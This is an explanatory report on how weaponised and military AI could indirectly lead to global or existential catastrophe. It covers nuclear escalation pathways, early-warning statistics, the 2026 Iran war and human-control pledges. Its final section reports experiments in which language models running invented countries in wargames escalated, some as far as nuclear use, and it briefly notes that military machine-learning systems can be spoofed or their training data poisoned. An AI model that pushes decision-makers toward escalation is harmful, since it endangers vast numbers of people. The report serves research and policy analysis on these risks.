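# Weaponised AI as an Indirect Existential Risk

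## What do "existential risk" and "weaponised AI" mean?

Weaponised AI is artificial intelligence that states or other groups use to carry out, direct, plan or enable attacks or coercion. An existential risk is the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Weaponised AI could lead to such a catastrophe indirectly. In one scenario, during a border crisis between two nuclear powers, an AI system that analyses satellite images misclassifies a military exercise as preparation for a missile launch. The government that relies on the system strikes first, its rival retaliates, and smoke from burning cities ruins harvests worldwide for several years. The survivors lose most of their industry and institutions, and their descendants never rebuild them.

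No machine in this chain of events rebels against the people who built it. The misclassification is a harmful event that might have stayed small if the government had been slower to act or more sceptical. The war and the famine together are a global catastrophe. The outcome is an existential catastrophe only because humanity fails to recover. If the survivors' descendants rebuilt after three hundred years, the war would still be the worst event in human history, but researchers in this field would not call it existential.

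The early links have a precedent that did not involve AI. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) recounts how a US warship dropped low-explosive depth charges on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and did not know whether war had begun. Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer, who held half of the firing key, consented. On any of the three other submarines in the operation, the agreement of these two officers would have been enough to fire. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord grants that Savitsky might not have fired in the end, but thinks a nuclear strike on the blockading fleet would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

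### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether those people can recover ("endurable") or not ("terminal"). Existential risks are both global and terminal. A genocide that destroys a people is terminal but local. A world war with conventional weapons is global but endurable, as is a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Bostrom did not count a small nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, as an existential risk because he thought humanity's potential would survive it.

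"Risk" here is subjective, meaning that it depends on what people know at the time. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the first test as an existential risk because the people who ran it had some reason to fear the outcome. The same reasoning applies to military software that nobody has observed in a real crisis. Not knowing how it would behave leaves some probability of disaster, though not necessarily a high one.

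Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later divided existential risks into four classes based on "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it ("permanent stagnation"), reach it in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it and then ruin its prospects. Permanent stagnation would include a collapse after nuclear war from which humanity never recovered, and a stable world regime that permanently blocked further technological change.

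Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A new dark age, however terrible, would not qualify if it ended. Ord describes every existential catastrophe as a kind of lock-in, in which humanity can no longer escape a bad set of futures. There could be no people left, no civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form with little or no value. Weaponised AI could plausibly contribute to any of these outcomes, and a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow deserves as much attention here as nuclear war.

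Bostrom borrows an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the line is drawn at permanence and not at some number of deaths. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He saw a much greater difference between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could still have a billion years of descendants. The argument depends on giving weight to people who do not yet exist. Readers who give them little weight will find the line less important, though still just as clear.

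Philosophers have not settled exactly how to define an existential catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, and whether an event counts because of what it led to or because of what one could expect when it happened. If expectations are what count, a nuclear war might be an existential catastrophe if recovery looked very unlikely when the war ended, even if the survivors did later recover.

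Under any of these definitions, anyone who claims that a chain of events ends in existential catastrophe has to explain the last step. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so a believable scenario of permanent collapse has to explain why they would not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) likewise requires an existential argument about AI to show how events reach at least one permanent endpoint despite the remaining chances of survival or restoration. Survival alone does not rule out existential catastrophe, because people could survive and still permanently lose civilisation or any meaningful say over their future.

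### Global catastrophe, and the end of a state

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe that falls short of an existential one. In an early and influential definition, Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković suggested that a disaster with 10,000 deaths might not count, while one with 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of damage, would. They left the thousandfold range between those death tolls undecided. This gap hardly matters for asteroid impacts or engineered pandemics, since the feared death tolls lie far above it, but it does matter for weapons. In a chapter on military AI written at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke point out that plausible scenarios involve hundreds of thousands or a few million deaths. They therefore set a working threshold of at least one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across at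 least several regions of the world.

This report uses "global catastrophe" in this sense from here on. Even a war that killed two million people in a single country would fall outside the definition. A global catastrophe can also be enormous and still be far from existential. The Second World War, which killed about 75 million people, falls well inside the definition, yet Bostrom observes that the world wars are barely visible on a graph of world population over the last century.

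Politicians and generals use "existential" differently, for a threat to the survival of a state or its government. The US and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An Iranian official could reasonably call that an existential threat, but it did not endanger humanity or even end the Iranian state, which Khamenei's son now leads. In Bostrom's terms, the destruction of a state or a people is a local terminal harm. A threat to one state can still become a danger to everyone if that state has nuclear weapons, because a government that expects to be destroyed has less to lose by escalating.

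### Risk factors and indirect pathways

An existential risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without being an existential risk itself. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which takes the term from Ord, includes anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond to such a catastrophe. The standard example is a great-power war, a war between powerful, technologically advanced nations. Such a war might leave humanity's prospects intact, but it could push the combatants to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund new, more dangerous ones, and it would wreck the cooperation needed to address other dangers.

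Ord measures a risk factor by asking how much the total risk would fall if the factor disappeared:

contribution of a factor = P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe if the factor were absent)

In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord guessed that removing all chance of great-power war would cut existential risk over the coming century by about a tenth. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty, which is more than Ord assigns to asteroids. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, but the method allows a direct comparison between a risk and a risk factor.

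Contributions measured this way overlap. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century that a great-power war breaks out, one side then releases an engineered pathogen, and the pathogen ends civilisation. Abolishing either great-power war or engineered pathogens would remove the whole 1%, so each factor contributes 1%, and adding the two would give twice the actual risk. The risk attributed to weaponised AI may therefore also be attributable to nuclear weapons or great-power rivalry.

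Ord calls the concept of a risk factor dangerous because it can make almost anything look relevant to existential risk. For example, better education might lower existential risk a little, and people who already cared about education could use the concept to justify work they wanted to do anyway. The remedy is to show each link between the factor and the catastrophe and estimate its strength.

An indirect pathway is a series of causes that leads to existential catastrophe only through a further hazard, such as nuclear war. On a direct pathway the AI system does the damage itself, as in the scenario of a superintelligent machine that takes control and disregards human welfare. The system can be quite limited on an indirect pathway. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look for causal routes from existing and near-term AI to existential risk that do not require a machine with general human-level intelligence.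 It is disputed whether a technology that works this way should be called an existential risk in its own right.

The distinction between direct and indirect pathways is separate from the more familiar one between people misusing or mishandling AI and AI acquiring harmful goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes debate about extinction as centring on these last two possibilities, but some cases fit neither. The governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe added the idea of structural risk, in which a technology does harm by changing the situation that everyone faces. For example, if software halves the time one army needs to plan a strike, rival commanders have less time to decide whether a warning is real. War by mistake becomes more likely, even though the software works as designed and nobody has misused it.

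### What counts as weaponised AI

Military AI is a wider category than weaponised AI because it includes every use by armed forces, and most of those uses are routine. Scott Bade, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026), compares the Pentagon to a giant office building, where AI is mostly used to predict maintenance needs and move supplies. However, weaponised AI also covers users who have no army, such as terrorist groups and criminals. Sorting weaponised AI by function is useful because each function contributes to a different hazard.

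| Function | What the system does | Further hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Select and attack targets without further human action once activated | Unintended clashes that start or widen a war; mass killing |
| Target selection and decision support | Give commanders assessments, targets or options | Mistaken strikes; a war too fast for careful review |
| Early warning | Look for signs of an attack in sensor data and intelligence | A false alarm that prompts a nuclear launch |
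| Cyberattack | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems | Failure of power grids or of nuclear command systems |
| Influence operations | Produce and spread persuasive or false material | Loss of trust in governments; a capture of power |
| Help in making other weapons | Speed up research and design | An engineered pandemic |

Weapons with some autonomy date back at least to the Second World War, when homing torpedoes sought their own targets. Dozens of countries now defend their ships with guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. A 2017 survey that Maas and colleagues cite found 49 deployed weapon systems able to engage targets without a human operator. Battlefield drones have since made such weapons far more familiar.

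The boundary between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is less sharp than it looks in the table. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, with a machine gun that an operator reportedly fired from more than a thousand miles away. AI corrected for a delay of more than a second and a half between the operator's commands and the gun's response. The gun was not autonomous, because a person chose the target and the moment, but the shot depended on the software. With a decision-support system, a person formally approves each target, but may have so little time, or so much confidence in the machine, that the approval means little.

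That doubt applies to Palantir's Maven Smart System, the most prominent military system of 2026. The US armed forces use it to combine intelligence and recommend targets, and it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. According to GZERO Media, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude, and a human still made the final decision on each strike.

On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and GZERO Media cautioned in March that people were blaming AI for failures even where there was no evidence of its use. If the reports are right, software helped to produce a lethal error at Minab, an example of the first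 link in an indirect pathway, though no global catastrophe followed. In November 2026 Iran's ambassador to the United Nations condemned "the weaponization of AI" before the Security Council, meaning its use by the United States and Israel. The definition in this report implies no condemnation and applies equally to a defender's use of AI.

### How the question arose

Fear of human extinction through war is much older than fear of AI; Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned of it in the 1950s. Bostrom's 2002 ranking of possible causes of sudden extinction listed nuclear holocaust and badly programmed superintelligence separately, and for years researchers mostly studied them that way. Those who worked on AI asked how to control future machines whose general intelligence would match or exceed that of humans, usually ones built in civilian laboratories. Maas and colleagues found that this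 literature drew on military history for analogies, such as how states had kept dangerous science secret or whether arms control treaties had held. But few researchers asked whether existing or near-term military AI could itself cause a global catastrophe.

A second group of scholars and diplomats did study military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. They have debated whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war and whether killing by machine offends human dignity, but have given much less attention to how many people the weapons could kill.

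The gap began to close between about 2018 and 2023. Some researchers moved away from single dramatic events and described existential risk as the product of many ordinary weaknesses in political and social systems, in which even narrow AI could play a part. Others studied how far the effects of particular weapons could scale. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) wrote that AI could worsen conflict by supplying new weapons, automating decisions that then go wrong, or changing the strategic position of states so that war looks more attractive. They found it hard to see how autonomous weapons could plausibly cause a global catastrophe directly, but thought that the spread of such weapons would raise the risk of one. Maas and colleagues likewise saw much more potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons than in autonomous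 weapons alone.

By 2025 the subject had entered general lists of AI dangers. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse risks from the most advanced AI, gives military escalation as one of four examples of catastrophic risk, alongside biological threats and failures of infrastructure and energy systems. It describes escalation as the seizure of advanced weapons, including nuclear arsenals, a narrower scenario than a war that starts through a misreading. However, *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a paper on AI agents for military hacking, argues that the danger is underrated by specialists in military ethics and by AI safety researchers, whose accounts of lost control it criticises as vague.

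## How could military AI lead to nuclear war?

A large nuclear war would easily meet the threshold for a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues cite a US war plan from 1962 that would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on US nuclear planning, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths once planners counted fallout over neutral and friendly states. Neither figure includes famine caused by smoke from burning cities. Military AI adds to this danger if it makes nuclear use more likely, which it could do without any direct role in the weapons.

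### Four kinds of escalation

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, classifies the ways a conflict can turn nuclear. His scheme, which Maas and colleagues adopt, separates intentional escalation from three unintentional kinds: inadvertent, accidental and catalytic.

In intentional escalation, a government knowingly takes a more dangerous step because it expects to benefit. For example, it might conclude from new tracking software that it can destroy all of a rival's missiles in one attack, and so launch one.

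Inadvertent escalation also starts with a deliberate act, but the government that takes it misjudges what it means to the other side. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes it as unknowingly crossing an adversary's red line. An air force might bomb a communications centre to cut off enemy troops, unaware that the enemy's nuclear orders pass through the same building.

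Escalation is accidental when nobody with authority and proper information decides to escalate. It can happen because a machine malfunctions, a person makes a mistake, or a government loses control of some of its forces. For example, an uncrewed aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon might lose contact with its base and fly into a rival's airspace.

In catalytic escalation, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. For example, a terrorist group might break into one country's warning network and plant signs of an incoming attack. In the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson notes that misperception is most likely in a crisis, when forces are already on alert and leaders are tempted to act first.

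Real crises would probably mix these kinds. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2022) imagines a "flash war" over Taiwan after China and the United States have rushed decision-support systems into service before they finished testing them. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Bots and fabricated videos inflame the dispute. By 07:20 the American system has detected cyber intrusions, manoeuvres by Chinese satellites and movements of mobile nuclear launchers, and it recommends a show of force. A US bomber flies over the strait. The Chinese system detects heavier American communications traffic, raises its estimate of the threat, and recommends a limited conventional strike on US bases. Chinese leaders agree at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike. Millions die, and the software's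 designers cannot explain afterwards how it reached its recommendations.

This fictional scenario shows what the chain of events requires, but it is not evidence of how likely such a war is. Each system treats the other side's reaction as further evidence of hostile intent, so two systems that both work as designed can still escalate a crisis. People approve the important steps, so the crisis leads to nuclear war only if they accept three recommendations in 35 minutes, each more dangerous than the last. One refusal, like Arkhipov's on the B-59, would have stopped the sequence.

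### Where AI meets nuclear command

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could cause this kind of escalation. In the most direct, a state automates nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union came close to this late in the Cold War with a system called Perimeter, or the "Dead Hand". Once officers had switched it on in a crisis, Perimeter would launch the Soviet arsenal if its sensors detected signs of a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. The launch would be more or less automatic, with only a few human operators involved. A state could also automate a narrower task, such as choosing targets after a leader has ordered a launch.

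Perimeter was built to guarantee retaliation, and Horowitz and colleagues expect the same motive to drive automation in future. A state that doubts its ability to hit back after an attack will find a risky automated system more attractive. They add that a ruler who fears a coup might automate nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people control them. If they are right, insecure governments are the main concern, and assurances from Washington or Beijing are weak evidence of what those governments would do.

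Time pressure is a problem even where people decide whether to launch. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles once its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. A missile can fly between continents in about half an hour, so the state's leader has minutes to decide. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, fears that AI could speed up military operations until leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand the situation. Daryl Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that an algorithm may give commanders a menu of options that omits the more creative ways out of a crisis. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, also points to automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

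Maas and colleagues add that a military AI system can cause this pressure before anyone deploys it. A government that merely believes its rival can plan a strike in minutes has reason to decide faster itself.

AI can also affect nuclear weapons through systems not usually thought of as nuclear, such as the electricity grid, intelligence networks, and the vehicles that transport or guard warheads. The Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy shows how the boundary between nuclear and other systems can disappear. Under this strategy, the US armed forces intend to link sensors and commanders across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, with AI organising and analysing the incoming data. One of the strategy's five lines of work is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate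 Military AI Risks*. A faulty assessment from software built for conventional war could then reach people who make nuclear decisions, even though its developers never tested it for that purpose and integration gives AI no authority to launch.

The information itself may be false. An adversary can tamper with a machine-learning system's training data, or feed a trained system inputs that it misidentifies with high confidence. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues knew of no full solution to such spoofing. Forged videos and documents could also mislead leaders directly. False information suits catalytic escalation well, because an outsider who wants two nuclear powers to fight can influence what they believe without having access to their weapons.

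Cyberattacks are a separate route to nuclear war because they threaten nuclear command systems whether or not those systems contain AI. AI that quickly finds weaknesses in computer code would help an attacker disrupt warning or communications. An intrusion could also cause a war the attacker never intended, because many networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and a defender who discovers an intruder in one may assume that a nuclear attack is coming. Identifying the intruder can take longer than the crisis lasts. When Maas and colleagues wrote their chapter, they found no evidence that states were systematically using AI-enabled cyber weapons, but that finding is now out of date. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models in use in cyberattacks, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions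 should involve humans, Bessent says*. Johnson calls the technology a double-edged sword, since defenders can also use it to detect intruders and to find flaws before an attacker does. Nobody has shown whether attackers or defenders of nuclear networks gain more from it.

### Hidden forces and the temptation to strike first

The sixth route is the erosion of strategic stability, which depends on some nuclear weapons being hard to find. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers so that no first strike can destroy them all. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the nuclear balance is stable only if neither side can attack first and destroy the other's ability to strike back. That ability survives today largely because an attacker has to find each launcher and track it until a weapon arrives. AI could make the search easier by sifting satellite images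 and other data, and cheap autonomous vessels could follow submarines.

Imagine two rival states, Arland and Borland, in a serious crisis. Arland has new software that appears to track most of Borland's mobile launchers.

1. Arland's generals conclude that a first strike would destroy most of Borland's missiles, so that retaliation would do much less damage than before.
2. They would still prefer peace. But if they think Borland is about to attack, striking first now looks better than waiting.
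3. Borland's leaders know or suspect all this. They fear losing their missiles before they can use them, so they move the launchers, raise their alert level and allow local commanders to fire if communications fail.
4. Arland's sensors detect these moves, which look like preparations for an attack. Arland's reasons for striking first grow stronger, and Borland can see that too.

A deliberately crude formula captures the temptation. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is about to attack, *D* the damage from absorbing its first strike, and *R* the damage from whatever weapons survive one's own first strike and come back in retaliation. Striking first then looks better than waiting when:

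*q* × *D* > *R*, or equivalently *q* > *R* / *D*

If the rival's forces are well hidden, *R* is nearly as large as *D*, and a leader would need to be almost certain of an attack before striking. If tracking cuts *R* to a twentieth of *D*, a 5% suspicion is enough. The formula leaves out conscience, allies, and the chance that the crisis will pass, all of which hold leaders back. Every quantity in it is a leader's estimate, which may be wrong. Arland's generals act on the retaliation they expect, and if their software is worse than they think, they will start the war anyway and suffer far more than they planned for. Borland's leaders respond to what they think Arland can do, so they might put their missiles on hair-trigger alert because of a tracking system that has never worked.

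Suppose Borland has 20 launchers, and Arland has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is about 12% (0.9^20), and on average two would survive. At 99% per launcher, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to about 82%. A disarming strike therefore requires near-perfect performance, and two surviving missiles could still destroy two cities. This is the best reason to doubt that a sober government would ever try one. It reassures Borland less, because Borland does not know whether Arland's figure is 50%, 90% or 99%, and so has good reason to prepare for the worst.

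The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that such vulnerability may push a nuclear state towards launch on warning. The attacker need not have nuclear weapons, because AI-enabled conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear command systems. Kimball writes that India used such weapons to attack nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but gives no details. The case shows that a government may take the risk, but Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so escalation is not inevitable. Surveillance alone could have a similar effect. Maas and colleagues point out that drones lingering near a rival's nuclear forces may look like scouts for a first strike, even if they are only there to watch.

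### What an alarm is worth

Fear of losing one's missiles makes the quality of warning systems more important, and better warning is among the strongest arguments for using AI. An invented example shows how much it could help. Suppose that the chance of a real nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, that a warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, or about 2,700 years, one would expect a single attack and about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is:

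P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 1%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, perhaps by recognising the reflections and civilian rocket launches that fooled the older software, there would be about ten false alarms in a million days, and about 9% of all alarms would be real. That would be a great improvement, because a frightened officer would have to make the right call 90 fewer times.

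Yet ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, and people would find this harder to believe than before. The new system gives a false alarm about once every 270 years, compared with about once every 27 for the old one, so an officer could spend a whole career with the new system without seeing one and would naturally come to trust it.

Higher accuracy could even make a mistaken war more likely. A leader might believe, as in Arland's case, that tracking has lowered the threshold for striking first to 5%. The old system's alarms are real 1% of the time, so the leader would wait. The new system's alarms are real 9% of the time, which is above the threshold. A leader who applied the threshold mechanically would ignore all 100 of the old system's false alarms but act on all ten of the new system's. Few leaders would behave so mechanically, but the example shows why judging a warning system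 requires considering the nuclear posture it serves.

Confirmation from a second warning system is more useful than a better algorithm. If a separate radar with the same error rates also reports an attack on the same day, the chance that the attack is real rises from 1% to 99%. This calculation holds only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. If one AI model combines both sets of data, or if developers trained both systems on similar examples, one flaw could produce both warnings, and the second would add little evidence. Leaders also need enough time to wait for the radar's report.

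The figure also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a crisis where the daily chance of attack was one in a thousand, an alarm from the old system would be real about 91% of the time. Estimating that chance is a political judgement about what the rival wants, for which decades of peacetime sensor data provide little evidence. Crises also bring unusual troop movements and alerts, which could make false alarms more frequent just when leaders are most ready to believe them.

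This kind of judgement mattered on 26 September 1983, at a time of high tension between the superpowers. Shortly after midnight, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not be sure that the report was wrong, but told his superiors it was a false alarm. According to Ord, Petrov thought an American first strike with only five missiles too unlikely. Sunlight glinting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov in effect did the calculation above by intuition, starting from how unlikely the attack was rather than from the satellite report. Another officer might have passed the warning on, with unclear consequences. One good decision does not show that people in Petrov's position are reliable, but it does show that they can catch a false alarm if they have a few minutes and feel free to question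 the warning.

### Reasons to doubt the chain

Critics can object that there is little demand for automated launch. Maas and colleagues find that few states seem seriously interested in it. Some American commentators have called for a US version of the Dead Hand, but senior defence officials have rejected the idea, and Chinese military AI programmes do not appear to focus on automated launch. Johnson sees a broad consensus among nuclear states and experts against delegating launch decisions to AI, but considers it fragile and thinks it might not survive a race for advantage. This is a good objection to the popular image of a computer starting a nuclear war, but it does not apply to the other five routes, which all end with a person giving the order.

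Hidden forces are also likely to stay hidden for some time. Maas and colleagues report the view that developers lack enough reliable images of nuclear targets, such as mobile launchers, to train recognition software, and that this shortage will last. Horowitz and colleagues stress that a disarming strike needs locations in real time, so even a good hour-old image is of little use. These assessments were made between 2019 and 2022, and image recognition has improved a great deal since then. Better algorithms alone do not supply missing data, though, or remove the difficulty of seeing through seawater.

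In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND Corporation researcher Edward Geist takes the objection further, arguing that AI can help those who hide as well as those who search, because it can also generate decoys and misleading signals. If deception keeps pace with detection, the battlefield may become more confusing instead of more transparent. This confusion would make hidden missiles safer, since an attacker who cannot trust its information about where they are has more reason to hold back. But it would be harmful in early warning, where leaders need to know whether an attack is real.

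The main objection is that AI may make nuclear war less likely. Horowitz and colleagues observe that automation has improved safety in nuclear power stations and airliners, and expect that good applications could reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. If software cuts the analysis of a warning from ten minutes to two, the leader has eight more minutes to think. Johnson suggests that AI could also help missiles and submarines survive attack, defend command networks against intruders, and guard warheads against theft. Each of these would make a state more confident that it can retaliate, and so less tempted to strike first.

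Policy, rather than the technology, determines whether the leader gets the eight minutes. A government could use them for deliberation, or it could shorten its whole decision process by eight minutes to stay ahead of its rival.

History is also somewhat reassuring. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, although accidents have often raised tensions. They cite work by the political scientist Dan Reiter, who states in its title that preemptive wars "almost never happen". But nuclear weapons have existed for only about eighty years, and modern AI has been part of the surrounding systems for almost none of that time, so the record cannot rule out a small annual risk. It does count against the claim that a false alarm would usually lead to war. On the evidence so far, AI could raise or lower the probability of nuclear war, depending on where a state uses it and how much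 time its leaders keep to make decisions. No one has measured the net effect, and experiments with language models in simulated crises address only part of the question.

### Human control and its limits in late 2026

Governments have concentrated on the first route. In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States undertook to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025). On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) called the first step of its kind between the two countries. Russia has also affirmed the principle, and India and Pakistan have issued similar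 statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The two exceptions among the nine nuclear-armed states are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially acknowledged its arsenal.

Agreement on the principle has not extended to a UN resolution on the wider problem. The Observer Research Foundation reports that 118 states voted for General Assembly resolution 80/23, which concerns AI in nuclear command, and nine voted against it. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states were among the opponents: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

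In July 2026 a group of Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican and issued a non-binding appeal to governments. They called for a treaty to prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations, as Mia Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026), the text of the appeal as published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, covers alert levels, decision time and cyber operations as well as launch decisions.

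The appeal came five months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty that limited the US and Russian nuclear arsenals. The US and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, and China has more than 600, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The treaty's expiry matters to the tracking problem because a state that doubts whether its missiles would survive an attack can build more of them, and no treaty now stops Washington or Moscow from doing so.

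At a summit in Washington in September, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 19 November the two met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that they pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks but reached no concrete agreement on arms. China still wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepts limits of its own.

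The following day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This is broader than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations, where an escalation like Johnson's flash war would begin. However, Bessent announced it in a television interview and did not define "major" or "involved". Human involvement may not be enough to prevent such an escalation, since every leader in Johnson's story was involved.

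A pledge to keep humans in charge of launch decisions addresses one of the six routes and leaves five open.

| Route | Does the pledge close it? | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Yes, if states keep their word | A binding agreement among the nuclear powers (Kimball) |
| Time pressure | No; a person decides, perhaps in minutes | Longer decision times and an end to launch on warning (Rome Declaration) |
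| Peripheral systems | No | Separate nuclear from conventional command systems (Johnson) |
| Corrupted information | No; a person may decide on false evidence | Technical "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation (Kimball) |
| Cyberattack | No | Prevent cyber operations against nuclear command (Rome Declaration) |
| Strategic stability | No | Lower alert levels and verifiable cuts in arsenals (Rome Declaration) |

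The 2022 pledge by the three Western powers goes a little further, because it covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. Their paper also endorses procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options. Even so, a human analyst who reads out a machine's conclusion satisfies the promise of "involvement". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* notes that the 2024 US-China statement never defined how human control should work in practice. It argues that leaders must at least know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to question its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

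Checking whether a rival meets such a standard would be difficult. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI systems have no comparable test that experts from both sides would accept as conclusive.

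## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

The pledges to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches largely leave open who, or what, prepares the advice those humans receive. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, could write much of it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a staff officer at US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it to suggest deterrent options for the commander. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast summarised the argument of advocates who would go further and have AI supply a list of possible courses of action when a president has only minutes to decide. If that list leans towards force, the president may make a bad decision despite being free to choose.

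Tong Zhao, a security researcher at Princeton University, says in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that major powers already use AI in wargames, exercises in which players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict. Zhao is unsure how much they use it in real military decisions, but expects planners to have the strongest incentive to rely on it when time is shortest. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-powered opponent. Other researchers have let models run both sides to see which actions the models take.

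### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries. Each simulation began in peacetime, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models tested escalated to some degree. Arms races developed, a few runs ended in nuclear use, and the researchers found the escalation hard to predict. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, later said of such experiments that "the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation" (quoted in The Decoder).

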